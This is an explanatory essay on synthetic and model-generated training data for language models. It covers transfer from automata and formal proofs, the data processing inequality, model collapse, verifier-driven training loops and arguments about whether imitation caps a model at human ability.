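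Other evidence also suggests the benefits are specific. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained models to track a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to leave. After training on billions of tokens of text and some fine-tuning, these models scored up to 3.9 points higher on questions that require several dependent steps, although they were no better at predicting text. They showed no consistent gain on questions that only compare separate facts. Training on a queue, in which the first item added leaves first, didn't help.

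The stack data helped most when it came before the text. Mixing the two worked much less well, and putting the stack data after the text removed the benefit. Stern and colleagues lean towards mixing, because in their experiments models quickly lost the ability to predict the artificial data once training on text began. Both findings can hold if a model can forget a particular exercise but keep some of the internal mechanisms it developed to do it.

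In *Logic Before Language* (2026), Cheng, Aletras and Valentino trained language models on formal proofs, then on about 100 billion tokens of text. Compared with training on text alone, this lowered perplexity by only 1% but raised average accuracy on 17 elementary language tasks from 77.3% to 87.4%. The gain in accuracy may be exaggerated, because they kept only tasks on which at least one model trained on proofs had reached 80%. The proofs follow 247 patterns of inference that logicians worked out, so human concepts shape this data far more than they shape random automata.

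Together, these studies make it likely that data with no human content can teach a model some general skills, mainly finding and reusing information in its context. The effect on overall text prediction is small and may disappear in a well-tuned model trained on plenty of text.

### Skills, facts and conventions

Lee and colleagues hypothesize that text works as training data because of its structure rather than its meaning. They hope that models will eventually be pretrained entirely on synthetic data and then use a limited, carefully chosen set of human texts "to acquire semantics".

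Their experiments are a long way from replacing human text. After the warm-up on automata, every model trained on at least 24 times as many tokens of human-made data, and the largest model on about 600 times as many. Adding more automata data also didn't always keep helping, as it should if automata could replace text. The gain levelled off after a moderate amount with ten or fifteen cell states, though it was still growing with two. Hu and colleagues found that adding more brackets eventually did harm. Jiang and colleagues report the largest saving, matching a model's usual loss with 45% less web text, but their model still needed the other 55%.

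Lee and colleagues also tested automaton-trained models on text without first training them on any. To do this, they translated the text's tokens into the automaton's vocabulary. A little automaton training made the models slightly better at predicting text, but with further training their performance on text and on automaton data diverged.

No amount of automaton data can teach a model the capital of France, because the networks and starting grids were random and had no connection to geography. In Shannon's terms, the mutual information between the capital and the entire set of automaton sequences is zero. Even with unlimited computing power, someone who studied every grid would be as uncertain about the capital as before. The same is true of facts that an instrument could supply, such as the boiling point of water, and of conventions such as the meaning of a word.

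Models still need human text, even though structure learned from other data transfers. A model can learn from automata to notice that a symbol has appeared before and to expect what followed it last time. This skill helps it read a story about Paris but doesn't teach it anything about Paris. Most tasks that people care about require both this kind of skill and knowledge from human text. To solve a word problem about sharing apples, a model must keep track of quantities and know what "half as many" means.

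Yamaguchi and colleagues found a sign of this dependence when they removed web text from the later training and left only code and mathematics. The average gain from the bracket warm-up fell from 1.9 points to 0.2.

The distinction does not settle how much human text a model would need if it learned its general skills elsewhere. Nobody has trained a capable model the way Lee and colleagues envisage. In the closest test, Stern and colleagues gave a model 50 million tokens of text. A bracket warm-up raised its score on a broad set of benchmarks from 0.024 to 0.032, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A smaller model trained on plenty of fresh text without the warm-up scored 0.088.

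## Can a system create information by computing?

Models learned something about using context from random automata, although nobody had put any knowledge into the automata. A standard theorem in information theory seems to limit how far this can go. If computing on data never adds information, a system that has used up its data can only rearrange what it already has, however long it runs. The machine-learning blogger dblalock raises the same puzzle about training one language model on another's output, and answers that filtering the output adds information that generating it cannot.

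### The data processing inequality

The theorem is called the data processing inequality, and it relates three things. W is the source, meaning whatever someone wants to know about, such as the bias of a coin. X is the data collected from it. Y is anything a program makes from X, such as a summary, a trained model or a million pages of synthetic text. Then:

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

As before, I(X;W) is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about W on average. Suppose someone draws a card from a pack of eight, the king and queen of each suit. The card, W, carries three bits of uncertainty. A witness reports the suit, X, which removes two bits and leaves only the choice between king and queen. A program then converts the suit into a colour, Y, which on its own would remove only one bit. The program could instead write a long essay about the suit, but that still wouldn't reveal whether the card was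 a king or a queen.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. One can add up what X and Y together reveal about W in either order, and the total is the same:

I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". The program had no access to W except through X, so Y tells someone who has X nothing more about W, and I(W;Y|X) is zero. That leaves:

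I(W;Y) = I(W;X) − I(W;X|Y)

The last term is the information lost in processing, which was one bit in the card example. It can't be negative, because learning something never increases uncertainty on average.

The theorem still holds if a program tosses coins as it works, because tosses that have no connection to W add no information about W. The same reasoning applies to repeated training. Li and colleagues point out that a model that trains on its own output without any outside signal can at best keep the information it has about W.

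The theory that measures information by the length of the shortest program leads to a similar result. If K is that length and f is the processing step, then:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Here c is a fixed constant. A short program and its input are a short description of the program's output, however intricate that output looks. Together, the two results make a strong case that a closed system can't generate knowledge.

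### What changes for a learner with limited time

Finzi and colleagues reply that both results leave out the time that computing takes. Someone with unlimited time could work out everything that follows from X, so showing them the result of a computation would add nothing, but a real learner can't do this. The algorithm behind AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess from the rules and games against itself, is short, but a person who has only the algorithm does not have the skill stored in the trained network.

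Their theorem about the pseudorandom generators described earlier makes the reply precise. Such a generator turns a random seed of k bits into a string of n bits. For a reader with limited computing time, this adds nearly n − k bits of time-bounded entropy, the part of the information that looks random.

The reason is roughly a proof by contradiction. Suppose a fast program could describe the generator's strings in far fewer than n bits on average. No program can do this for truly random strings, so anyone could tell the two kinds of string apart by running the program and checking the length of its descriptions. But by definition, no fast test can tell a pseudorandom generator's strings from truly random ones.

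However, the information created this way is only noise. The generator adds almost no epiplexity, or learnable structure, so its output would be useless as training data.

Finzi and colleagues use the theorem to advise against processing steps that have short and fast inverses. A reader who can undo a step with little computation can judge how likely an output is by recovering the input and judging that instead, so the output contains little that was not already in the input. Still, a step that is hard to undo may produce only noise, as the generator does.

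### Rules 15, 30 and 54

Finzi and colleagues trained language models on elementary cellular automata to see when computing creates structure. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A rule specifies the next state for each of the eight patterns three cells can form, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

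For each of three rules, the researchers started with random rows of 64 cells and applied the rule 48 times. The models had to predict the final row from the starting row, using a dataset of 100 million tokens.

| Rule | Next state of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's state, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is on | High | Low |
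| 54 | Its own state, reversed if either neighbour is on | Medium | High |

Each step of rule 15 moves the pattern one place to the right and flips every cell. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so apart from what happens at the edges, the final row is the starting row moved 48 places. The models learned this quickly and then had nothing left to learn. They made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly as they trained with more computing power, a sign that the rule produces a lot of learnable structure.

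All three datasets took the same amount of computing to produce, using almost identical programs. By Shannon's measure, the final rows in all three contain no new information for someone who has the starting rows and knows the rule. That person can work out a final row with 48 × 64 = 3,072 look-ups in a list of eight entries.

Even rule 30's unpredictability depends on the learner and the task. In a separate experiment with eight steps instead of 48, a model learned to predict the outcome as well as is theoretically possible. But when the task was to recover the starting row from the outcome, the model's loss stayed above the theoretical minimum.

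Another experiment with rule 54 helps explain where the structure comes from. Finzi and colleagues compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that wrote out the intermediate rows first. At first the direct model did better, and its estimated epiplexity rose with computing power. They attribute this to the model learning which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because that model had found the short rule and was applying it.

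The patterns in rule 54 are real and useful to a learner that lacks the computing power to run the rule, but a learner that can run it doesn't need them. Finzi and colleagues expect that more computing power will rarely make patterns unnecessary in natural data, where it usually reveals more structure.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the theory to markets, where what a model can learn also depends on what it already has. A model that sees only the prices from a simulator of financial crises can learn how falling prices force sales that push prices down further. If it also has the simulator's code, it may have almost nothing left to learn. In either case, the simulated crises follow the assumptions of the people who wrote the simulator. If they misunderstood how banks behave, running the simulator for longer would not correct the mistake.

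### Whether the theorem is wrong or only silent

Some researchers describe such results as breaking the data processing inequality. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure how much X helps someone predict a target when they may use only a limited family of predictors, V. The usable information is the drop in their best achievable loss once they see X. If X is an encrypted message, V contains ordinary language-processing programs and t is the decryption step, then:

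I_V(t(X) → target) > I_V(X → target) ≈ 0

Decryption has created usable information, which Xu and colleagues say invalidates the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, instead describes such cases as processing that makes existing information easier to use, which does not violate the inequality. This description is better because the inequality is a theorem about Shannon's measure and remains true of it. The corresponding statement about usable information, which is a different quantity, is false.

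In a blog post defending the inequality, lydianottingham argues that these counterexamples take the processing step as given, when choosing that step is often the hard part and itself requires information. One example, from a paper by Pimentel and Cotterell, starts with numbers drawn from a distribution whose mean is unknown. The processing step subtracts the true mean from each number, and the results are more informative than the originals. But this step requires already knowing the mean. In terms of the proof, Y has a connection to W that does not pass through X, so the theorem doesn't apply.

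The objection also applies to a language model's features. They may make a sentence easier to classify, but the model learned them from a huge corpus, which a fair account would include in X.

The blog post's argument works less well for Xu and colleagues' encryption example. The post points out that someone who tries every key gets many strings of gibberish and needs to know the language to recognise the right message. But Xu and colleagues chose RSA, a cipher with a published key that mathematically determines the secret one. A reader with enough computing time could therefore calculate the secret key and decrypt the message without learning anything more about the world.

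Finzi and colleagues make a related criticism, that usable information limits the time needed to run a predictor but not the time needed to find it. Their own measures put both times under one limit.

### A coin and a prime number

Two small examples show where each side is right. Suppose someone flips a coin ten times, gets seven heads, and then programs a computer to simulate a million flips with a 70% chance of heads. The coin's true chance of heads is W, the ten results are X, and the simulated flips are Y.

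Compare two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time and that it is fair. The ten real flips favour the first by a modest factor:

(0.7⁷ × 0.3³) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 2.3

The million simulated flips don't change this factor. The computer's setting came from the ten results, so given those results, any given sequence of simulated flips has the same probability whether the real coin is biased or fair. Someone who mistook the simulated flips for real ones would get a factor with more than 35,000 digits and be practically certain of a bias for which they had only weak evidence.

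Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove this for synthetic data in general. They use Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity θ. If S is synthetic data generated from X alone, then:

I_{X,S}(θ) = I_X(θ)

Having both datasets is no better than having only the real one. A person who receives only S can still learn from it, because a million simulated flips reveal the computer's 70% setting, but that person can learn at most what the ten real flips showed.

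Counting the heads extracts all the information the ten flips contain about the coin, so limited computing power makes no difference here. Synthetic data can improve an estimate when it adds knowledge from elsewhere. In another of Dale and colleagues' examples, an analyst knows that the recording process drops every second head, and could add heads to the data to correct for this. The improvement would come from the analyst's knowledge of the recording process.

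A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. This definition completely determines the 10,000th prime, but few people who know the definition could name that prime. It is 104,729, according to PrimePages' *104729* (2002). To check that this number is prime, a program only has to divide it by the 66 primes below its square root. To show that it is the 10,000th, the program also has to count the 9,999 primes before it.

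Someone who runs a program to compute the 10,000th prime learns its value without any data. In Shannon's theory, the prime is a constant with no uncertainty, so both sides of the data processing inequality are zero. The inequality still holds, but it doesn't show that the computation was pointless.

Philosophers have also long had trouble measuring what people learn from deduction. In Bar-Hillel and Carnap's 1952 theory of information, a statement carries more information the more possibilities it rules out. Logical truths rule out none, so they score zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014), Bar-Hillel and Carnap said their theory was not designed to measure what people learn from deduction, which they called "psychological information". Hintikka later tried to measure it, but most kinds of deduction still scored zero.

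In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) traces the difficulty to formal theories of knowledge in which anyone who knows some facts also knows all their consequences, which isn't true of real people. Most people can work out that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but far fewer can quickly find the prime factors of 1,591, although the answer is the same fact. Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a method that answers a family of questions in a reasonable time. A person can then know how to multiply quickly without knowing how to factor quickly. This supports the reply of Finzi and colleagues, because on this view a computation that produces a faster method has produced knowledge.

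### Facts that follow and facts that need observation

A fact is derivable, meaning that enough computing would reveal it, if it is the same in every possible world that fits the system's data and definitions. The 10,000th prime, for example, is 104,729 in all of them. If a fact differs between those worlds, the system needs a new observation to settle it. A fair coin and a biased coin could both have produced the same ten flips, so the system needs more flips to determine the coin's bias.

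Whether a system can derive a fact therefore depends on what information it already has. Learning an enemy's plans requires observation, such as intercepting an encrypted message about them. If the message and the published key together determine the plans, the system can then work them out by computing. When the data only make a claim more likely, computing can show how likely it is but can't strengthen the evidence.

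Mathematics is the clearest case of derivable facts. Theorems follow from axioms, and a computer can check a proof by computation alone, so a system can discover and verify new theorems without collecting any data. But derivable facts can take too much computation to find in practice. Aaronson describes a program that looks for a proof by trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits. The universe would decay long before it finished. Better methods find many proofs much faster, but nobody knows whether a fast method exists for all of them.

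Axioms also limit what a system can derive by computing. Gödel showed that no consistent set of axioms that a program can list is enough to prove every truth of arithmetic. Some mathematical statements therefore cannot be derived from a given set of axioms, and no instrument could settle them either. Mathematicians would have to adopt new axioms. In a 1956 letter, Gödel excluded the choice of axioms from the work that a fast proof-finding machine could take over.

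Chess is similar once a system has the rules. The rules determine whether White can force a win, yet, as Aaronson notes, a person can know the rules without knowing the answer. A system could in principle work out every good opening without seeing a human game. But the rules are a human convention, and however much it played, the system would need records of a particular grandmaster's games to learn which openings that player prefers.

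In chemistry it is harder to separate what can be computed from what must be observed. The laws of quantum mechanics and a few measured constants should be enough to derive how two known substances react. But those laws and constants came from observation, and an exact calculation for large molecules is far beyond any existing computer, so chemists use approximations and check them against experiments. As computing gets cheaper, they can calculate more of what they used to measure. Whether a result is derivable in principle is therefore a poor guide to whether a laboratory should calculate or measure it. Some facts, such as what is in an unlabelled bottle, can only be learned by observation, however much computing is available.

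History depends most on observation, because the past could have gone differently under the same laws. Only traces of it remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the examples of tree rings, which carry information about when a tree began to grow, and fossil footprints, which indicate that a dinosaur once lived in a region. These traces are informative only to someone who knows the regularity behind them, such as that a tree adds a ring each year. Given both, computing can reveal facts that no historian knew, for example by deciphering a coded letter or matching fragments of a torn one.

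But if a letter burned unread and nothing else depended on what it said, many different letters would fit the surviving evidence. A system could write a million plausible versions without learning anything more about what the real one said, just as the simulated flips gave no information about the coin's bias. The surviving evidence of what people said, intended or agreed in the past is mostly human writing. A system that didn't use this writing could still work out new mathematics, but it would have little evidence about these parts of the past.

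## When training on a model's own output degrades it and when it improves it

Language models can lose variety and accuracy when developers train them repeatedly on model-generated data, a process called model collapse. Something similar happens when someone estimates a coin's bias from ten real flips, replaces those flips with simulated ones, estimates the bias again from the simulation, and repeats. Even a million simulated flips do little harm if the person keeps the real ones. Developers also use model-generated data on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) points to several recent models with hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in their pretraining data.

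### How repeated copying loses variety

The simplest case of collapse uses a normal distribution, the bell curve, which has a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and repeat three steps:

1. Draw n samples from the current curve.
2. Calculate their mean, and their variance around that mean, dividing by n.
3. Throw the samples away and use the curve with the new mean and variance for the next round.

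The new variance is slightly too small on average, because samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. Each round multiplies the expected variance by (1 − 1/n), so after t rounds:

E[variance] = (1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, about 90% of the variance remains after 10 rounds, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. The mean also drifts, and after 100 rounds it is typically about 0.8 original standard deviations from the true mean.

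Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead, which keeps the expected variance at 1 but doesn't prevent collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance in each run still goes to zero. A typical run with n = 100 has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds, and the average stays at 1 only because a few runs have a very large variance. Larger samples delay the collapse roughly in proportion to their size.

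Suresh and colleagues also studied a model that records only how often each word occurs. If a sample misses a word, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and the word can never return. A word that occurred λ times in the original corpus survives k rounds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). For ten rounds, this lower bound is 63% for a word that occurred ten times and about 10% for a word that occurred once.

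The best-known study of collapse is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They distinguish early collapse, when rare cases disappear, from late collapse, when the output barely resembles the original data. They attribute collapse to small samples, models that can't represent the true distribution, and training methods that don't find the best fit.

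In their main experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. This lowered its perplexity on similar text from 115 to 34. Each model then generated a dataset of the same size to train the next one. When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity got worse by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the damage was minor.

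### Replacing real data or adding to it

Web text does not disappear when models add to it, so replacing all of it with model output is an unrealistic test. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacement with accumulation in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), using language models of 9 to 125 million parameters and a dataset of children's stories. The loss on test stories rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to all the earlier stories.

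Linear regression shows why. Suppose a model estimates d coefficients from T data points whose noise has variance σ², and each later model learns from data that its predecessors generated. After n rounds, the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is:

Replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

Accumulating: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The first formula comes from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. The sum in the second never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By round i, the newest batch makes up 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise adds 1/i² as much to the squared error as it would with replacement. With 10 coefficients, 111 data points and a noise variance of 1, the error after 100 rounds is 10 with replacement and 0.16 with accumulation.

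When Gerstgrasser and colleagues let a purely synthetic dataset grow as fast as the accumulated one, the models still got worse, though more slowly, so having more data is not the whole explanation. Faster growth can stop the decline. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), if the first round has n samples and the sample size doubles every round, the squared error in estimating a mean levels off at 2/n, compared with 1/n for real data alone. But after 20 doublings, a round needs about a million times as much data as the first.

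Accumulation only limits the damage if no new real data arrives. In practice, developers who collect web pages get some new human writing mixed with synthetic text, and often can't tell which is which. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analysed this situation for normal distributions. They prove that the estimates converge to the truth if any fixed share of each new batch is real, however small. Convergence can be extremely slow, though. If a share α of each batch is synthetic and α is more than half, the squared error of the mean falls in proportion to N^(−2(1−α)), where N is the total number of samples:

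| Synthetic share of new data | Growth in total data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About 10¹⁵ times |

A web that is 99% synthetic would therefore be very different in practice from one that is 40% synthetic, even though neither leads to collapse in the limit. Turgeman and Tirer calculate that if 90% to 95% of a million samples are synthetic, detecting the synthetic ones perfectly would multiply the number of real samples the data is worth by about 1,000.

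*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse. Some of this disagreement is probably about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four phenomena that researchers call model collapse, including error that grows without limit and output that shrinks to a few typical cases. A little synthetic data could make a model worse than one trained only on real data, without making each generation worse than the last.

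### Open and closed training loops

None of these loops includes a check on the output. Li and colleagues, whose proof of the data processing inequality appears above, argue that such checks explain why some synthetic data works so well. They call a training loop closed if everything new in it comes from the current model and random chance. A loop is open if an external signal S, such as a proof checker, an environment or a fixed rubric, adds information about the source W that the model M doesn't have:

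I(W; M_next) ≤ I(W; M) + I(W; S|M)

In a closed loop, the last term is zero, which leaves the earlier limit on models that train on their own output. In an open loop, the model's information about W can rise, but the formula gives only an upper limit, so a good signal doesn't guarantee that the model will learn from it.

The signal also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues trained a judge model on its own earlier verdicts, without giving it a rubric. It graded the same answers in every round but accepted fewer each time, and eventually rejected nearly all of them. Random errors did less damage. Another judge scored 1,000 answers 16 times each and was fully consistent on only 24%, yet training with its scores still worked well.

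Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because they don't cancel out. When Li and colleagues trained a judge with all the correct examples from one family of models and all the incorrect ones from another, it learned to recognise length and style instead of correctness. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that biased selection can speed up collapse, so a poor filter may be worse than no filter.

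Li and colleagues' clearest example of an external signal is a proof checker, but it doesn't fit their formula well. Whether a proof is valid can be derived, just as the 10,000th prime can, so the checker's verdict carries no information in Shannon's sense. The verdict helps only a learner with limited computing time, and a closed loop, with no external signal, might help such a learner too.

### Proof checkers and stronger teachers

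In rejection sampling, a model writes many attempts at each problem, a checker removes the bad ones, and developers fine-tune the model on the rest. If one in 20 attempted proofs is valid, learning that a particular attempt passed provides log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information. The method needs both random sampling to produce varied attempts and a checker to select among them.

Rejection sampling fits the criterion well if the definition of "information" accounts for limited computing time. It can still make the training data less varied, because easy theorems produce more accepted proofs than hard ones. Unless developers limit the number of proofs per theorem, the data will drift towards what the model already does well. The checker also can't select a proof that the model never writes.

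Distillation trains a "student" model on the output of another model, usually a stronger one. Li and colleagues count a fixed teacher as an external signal, which is reasonable because the teacher has learned things the student hasn't. But the signal is external only to the student. Without new data or checks, the two models together gain no information about the world, and if the teacher later trains on the student's writing, they form a closed loop. A teacher may also pass on traits unrelated to the subject of its text.

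### Why paraphrases can help

Nobody has to check a paraphrase against the world, and it should contain no facts beyond those in the document and the model that rewrote it. Yet training on paraphrases often helps. Niklaus and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. For the rewritten versions, half the tokens were web text and half were rewrites of similar web text:

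| Training data | Average score on 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The web text, without rewrites | 11.82 |
| Best existing web corpus tested | 13.77 |
| With rewrites in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| With tutorials | 14.30 |
| With lists of questions and answers (FAQs) | 14.45 |
| With tables | 14.83 |
| With mathematics problems | 15.31 |

The new format seems to matter more than the new wording. The benchmarks probably exaggerate the advantage somewhat, since they include tests of mathematics and table reading.

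The improvement doesn't seem to have come mainly from distillation, in which the rewriting model adds knowledge of its own. If it had, larger rewriting models should have helped more, but mathematics problems from a model with 27 billion parameters were slightly less useful than those from a model with one billion (14.76 against 15.31). Even student models with 6.2 billion parameters did about as well with the smaller model's problems as with the larger model's. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, also reports that a model can improve its own pretraining with synthetic data made from a fixed set of human text, without help from any existing instruction-tuned model.

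Paraphrases may also help by preventing rote learning. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), models that trained repeatedly on the same text improved for about 20 exposures and then got sharply worse. Paraphrases prevented this decline and helped models with 7 billion parameters or more learn facts, but slightly harmed a model with 1 billion. Processing many examples before each update also prevents the decline, and paraphrases gave no consistent benefit when models were trained this way. The study measured how well models learned particular facts, so it doesn't contradict the gains that Niklaus and colleagues found with small models on general benchmarks.

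Helpful paraphrases make existing information easier to learn, so they are consistent with the data processing inequality. They are harder to reconcile with the open-loop criterion, because whether the loop is open depends on what the paraphrases are compared with. The loop is closed relative to the original documents, which already contain the facts, but open relative to what the model has learned so far. If the comparison is with what the model has learned, any document it hasn't fully learned counts as an external signal, and the criterion can't predict which ways of rewriting that document will help.

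### Improvement without any check

Unfiltered self-training is the hardest case for the criterion. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small base model, write about 5 million tokens without a prompt. They then trained the model on this text 40 times, changing its parameters only slightly at each step. Its scores in reasoning, mathematics and programming rose. Training on the same amount of ordinary text didn't produce these gains. On school mathematics problems, the largest gain appeared early and then faded.

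The model could have improved because its training text happened to resemble the test questions. To check, Alemohammad and colleagues trained one copy on the samples most similar to the mathematics problems and another on the least similar. Both copies improved by almost the same amount.

Self-training may bring out abilities that pretraining left partly unused. An experiment with Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public, supports this. The researchers gave a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters the openings of 30,000 text passages from its training data. Before self-training, it could continue about 540 word for word, but afterwards only about 34. Its scores on two tests of reasoning and common sense rose by about 2.5 and 1.5 points.

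The model had lost some information about its training data, as one would expect in a closed loop, but had become better at the tests. This result is consistent with the theorem about closed loops, which concerns how much information a model has, not how well the model uses it. But the result contradicts Li and colleagues' broader claim that synthetic data helps only when an external signal enters the loop.

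The experiment used only one round of generated text, so it doesn't show that a model could keep improving this way. Because some gains fade, a developer would also need a test to know when to stop, and the test would be an external signal.

The same procedure worked much less well on LLaMA-3.2-1B, which improved only on multiple-choice tests, showed no gain in mathematics and got worse at programming. The results also depended on which model wrote the text. The small Qwen model improved most when trained on its own writing, and next most on text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model in the same series. Text from the more capable Qwen3-8B, which has a different training recipe, helped less. LLaMA's text helped least and often made the model worse.

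LLaMA learned no more from Qwen's text than from its own, so Qwen's text wasn't simply better. Predictability didn't explain the difference either. The small Qwen model could predict one set of its own text and one set of LLaMA's almost equally well, but only training on its own text improved its reasoning. Alemohammad and colleagues suspect that training on the two sets changes the model's parameters in different directions, though they didn't measure this. They studied only a few small models, but their results suggest that text from a stronger model isn't always better for training.

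### The value of older models' text

The essayist Gwern argues in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* that future models should learn from the writing of older ones, for four reasons:

- **History:** a model that knows the habits and typical errors of GPT-3 can recognise its text and treat it with caution.
- **Lost sources:** older models learned from data that developers have since deleted or can no longer license. Their users also gave them private documents, parts of which survive only in the answers.
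- **Human selection:** a person who publishes the best of 1,024 outputs adds up to 10 bits of information, and one who points out a mistake may add more.
- **Stored computation:** an answer may take a long search to find but only a moment to read. A model can learn good chess moves from games played by a chess program, even though the rules already determine which moves are best.

Machine-written text can carry information that a new model couldn't get elsewhere, because the original sources have been lost or because people selected which outputs to keep. The argument from computation is similar to Finzi and colleagues' reply to the data processing inequality. But the benefits depend on whether the text comes with a record of how it was made. If a web page doesn't show that someone chose an answer from 1,024 attempts, or that a chess program supplied the moves, it is harder for a model to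 distinguish that page from careless output.

Gwern also considers collapse results irrelevant to real training, because developers never throw away all their real data. This is a fair criticism of experiments that replace all the real data with synthetic text, but it is less convincing against Turgeman and Tirer's result, in which learning slows drastically once synthetic text dominates, even though real data keeps arriving.

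### Machine origin, missing checks and lost variety

Gerstgrasser and colleagues used TinyStories, a collection written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as the original "real" data in their experiment. Models got worse when their training data no longer included these stories and stayed stable when it did, as one would expect with human text. This shows that collapse is a drift away from whatever data came first, regardless of who wrote it. The researchers also tested the models on TinyStories, so the experiment did not measure whether machine-written stories are as good as human ones.

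Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, training more than 1,000 models. They used the same language model to rephrase web pages and to write textbooks, which took only their topics from the web. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on textbooks alone gave notably worse results, with some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict.

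A machine wrote both kinds of text, so machine origin can't explain the difference between them. The rephrased pages kept the web's facts and much of its variety, while the textbooks depended far more on one model's knowledge and writing tendencies. However, this was only one round of training, on models with at most 3 billion parameters.

The way developers generate text also reduces its variety. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) describes how common settings that avoid improbable words remove rare cases from the data, and later models lose some of their skills as a result. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' replacement experiments, loss rose faster when the models chose their most probable words more often. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, and this may have caused some of the damage they found.

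Most of the damage in these experiments therefore seems to come from lost variety and a lack of new information or checks. Machine origin matters mainly because machine-written text often has these problems. A person who writes about a flood has usually seen it or spoken to someone who did, while a model without documents or instruments can use only its training. If developers give the model a sensor reading, a new document or a proof checker, its text can contain new information. Without these, they still need people to report what has changed.

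## Does predicting human text limit a model to human ability?

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate its data, and people wrote most of that data. People often conclude that such a model can at best be as good as people. This argument assumes that training pushes a model to match whatever produced its text, and that human ability produced it.

The first premise is a mathematical fact. If Q is the true distribution of the text and P is the model's, the model's average loss is:

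E[log₂ 1/P(X)] = H(Q) + D(Q‖P)

H(Q) is the text's own unpredictability, which no model can remove. D(Q‖P) measures how far the model's probabilities, P, are from the true ones, Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical, so no predictor can do better than an exact copy of the source.

The second premise is weaker, because Q describes texts rather than people. An exact copy of Q would predict every crossword solution, court verdict and laboratory result as well as the preceding words allow, which no person can do.

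### The case for a ceiling

David Silver and Richard Sutton made an influential version of the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025). Silver helped develop AlphaZero, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but they think imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects.

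They argue in part that high-quality human data is running out. But a shortage of new text could slow progress without limiting what a model can do with the text it has.

More fundamentally, Silver and Sutton claim that human data can't supply insights people don't yet have, such as new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits in nature, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by testing their ideas against the world. They warn that without such tests, even a sophisticated system would become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

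This works better for physics, where new ideas usually need new observations, than for theorems, which a system can often derive from known axioms.

Silver and Sutton also argue that training methods that rely on human judgement limit what a system can learn. If experts rate a system's advice before anyone has tried it, the system can't discover a strategy that the experts undervalue. Silver and Sutton would reward results instead, such as a change in a user's resting heart rate or a student's exam score. People can supply these results too, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good. Even a system trained on expert ratings may learn to do better than the experts, since people can often recognise a better proof or recipe than they could have produced.

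Learning from results has drawbacks too. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports an example from particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad. A system could in principle learn by trial and error to control the magnets that steer protons around CERN's Large Hadron Collider, but a single mistake could send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. In such cases, it is much safer to learn from written records of other people's mistakes than from new experience.

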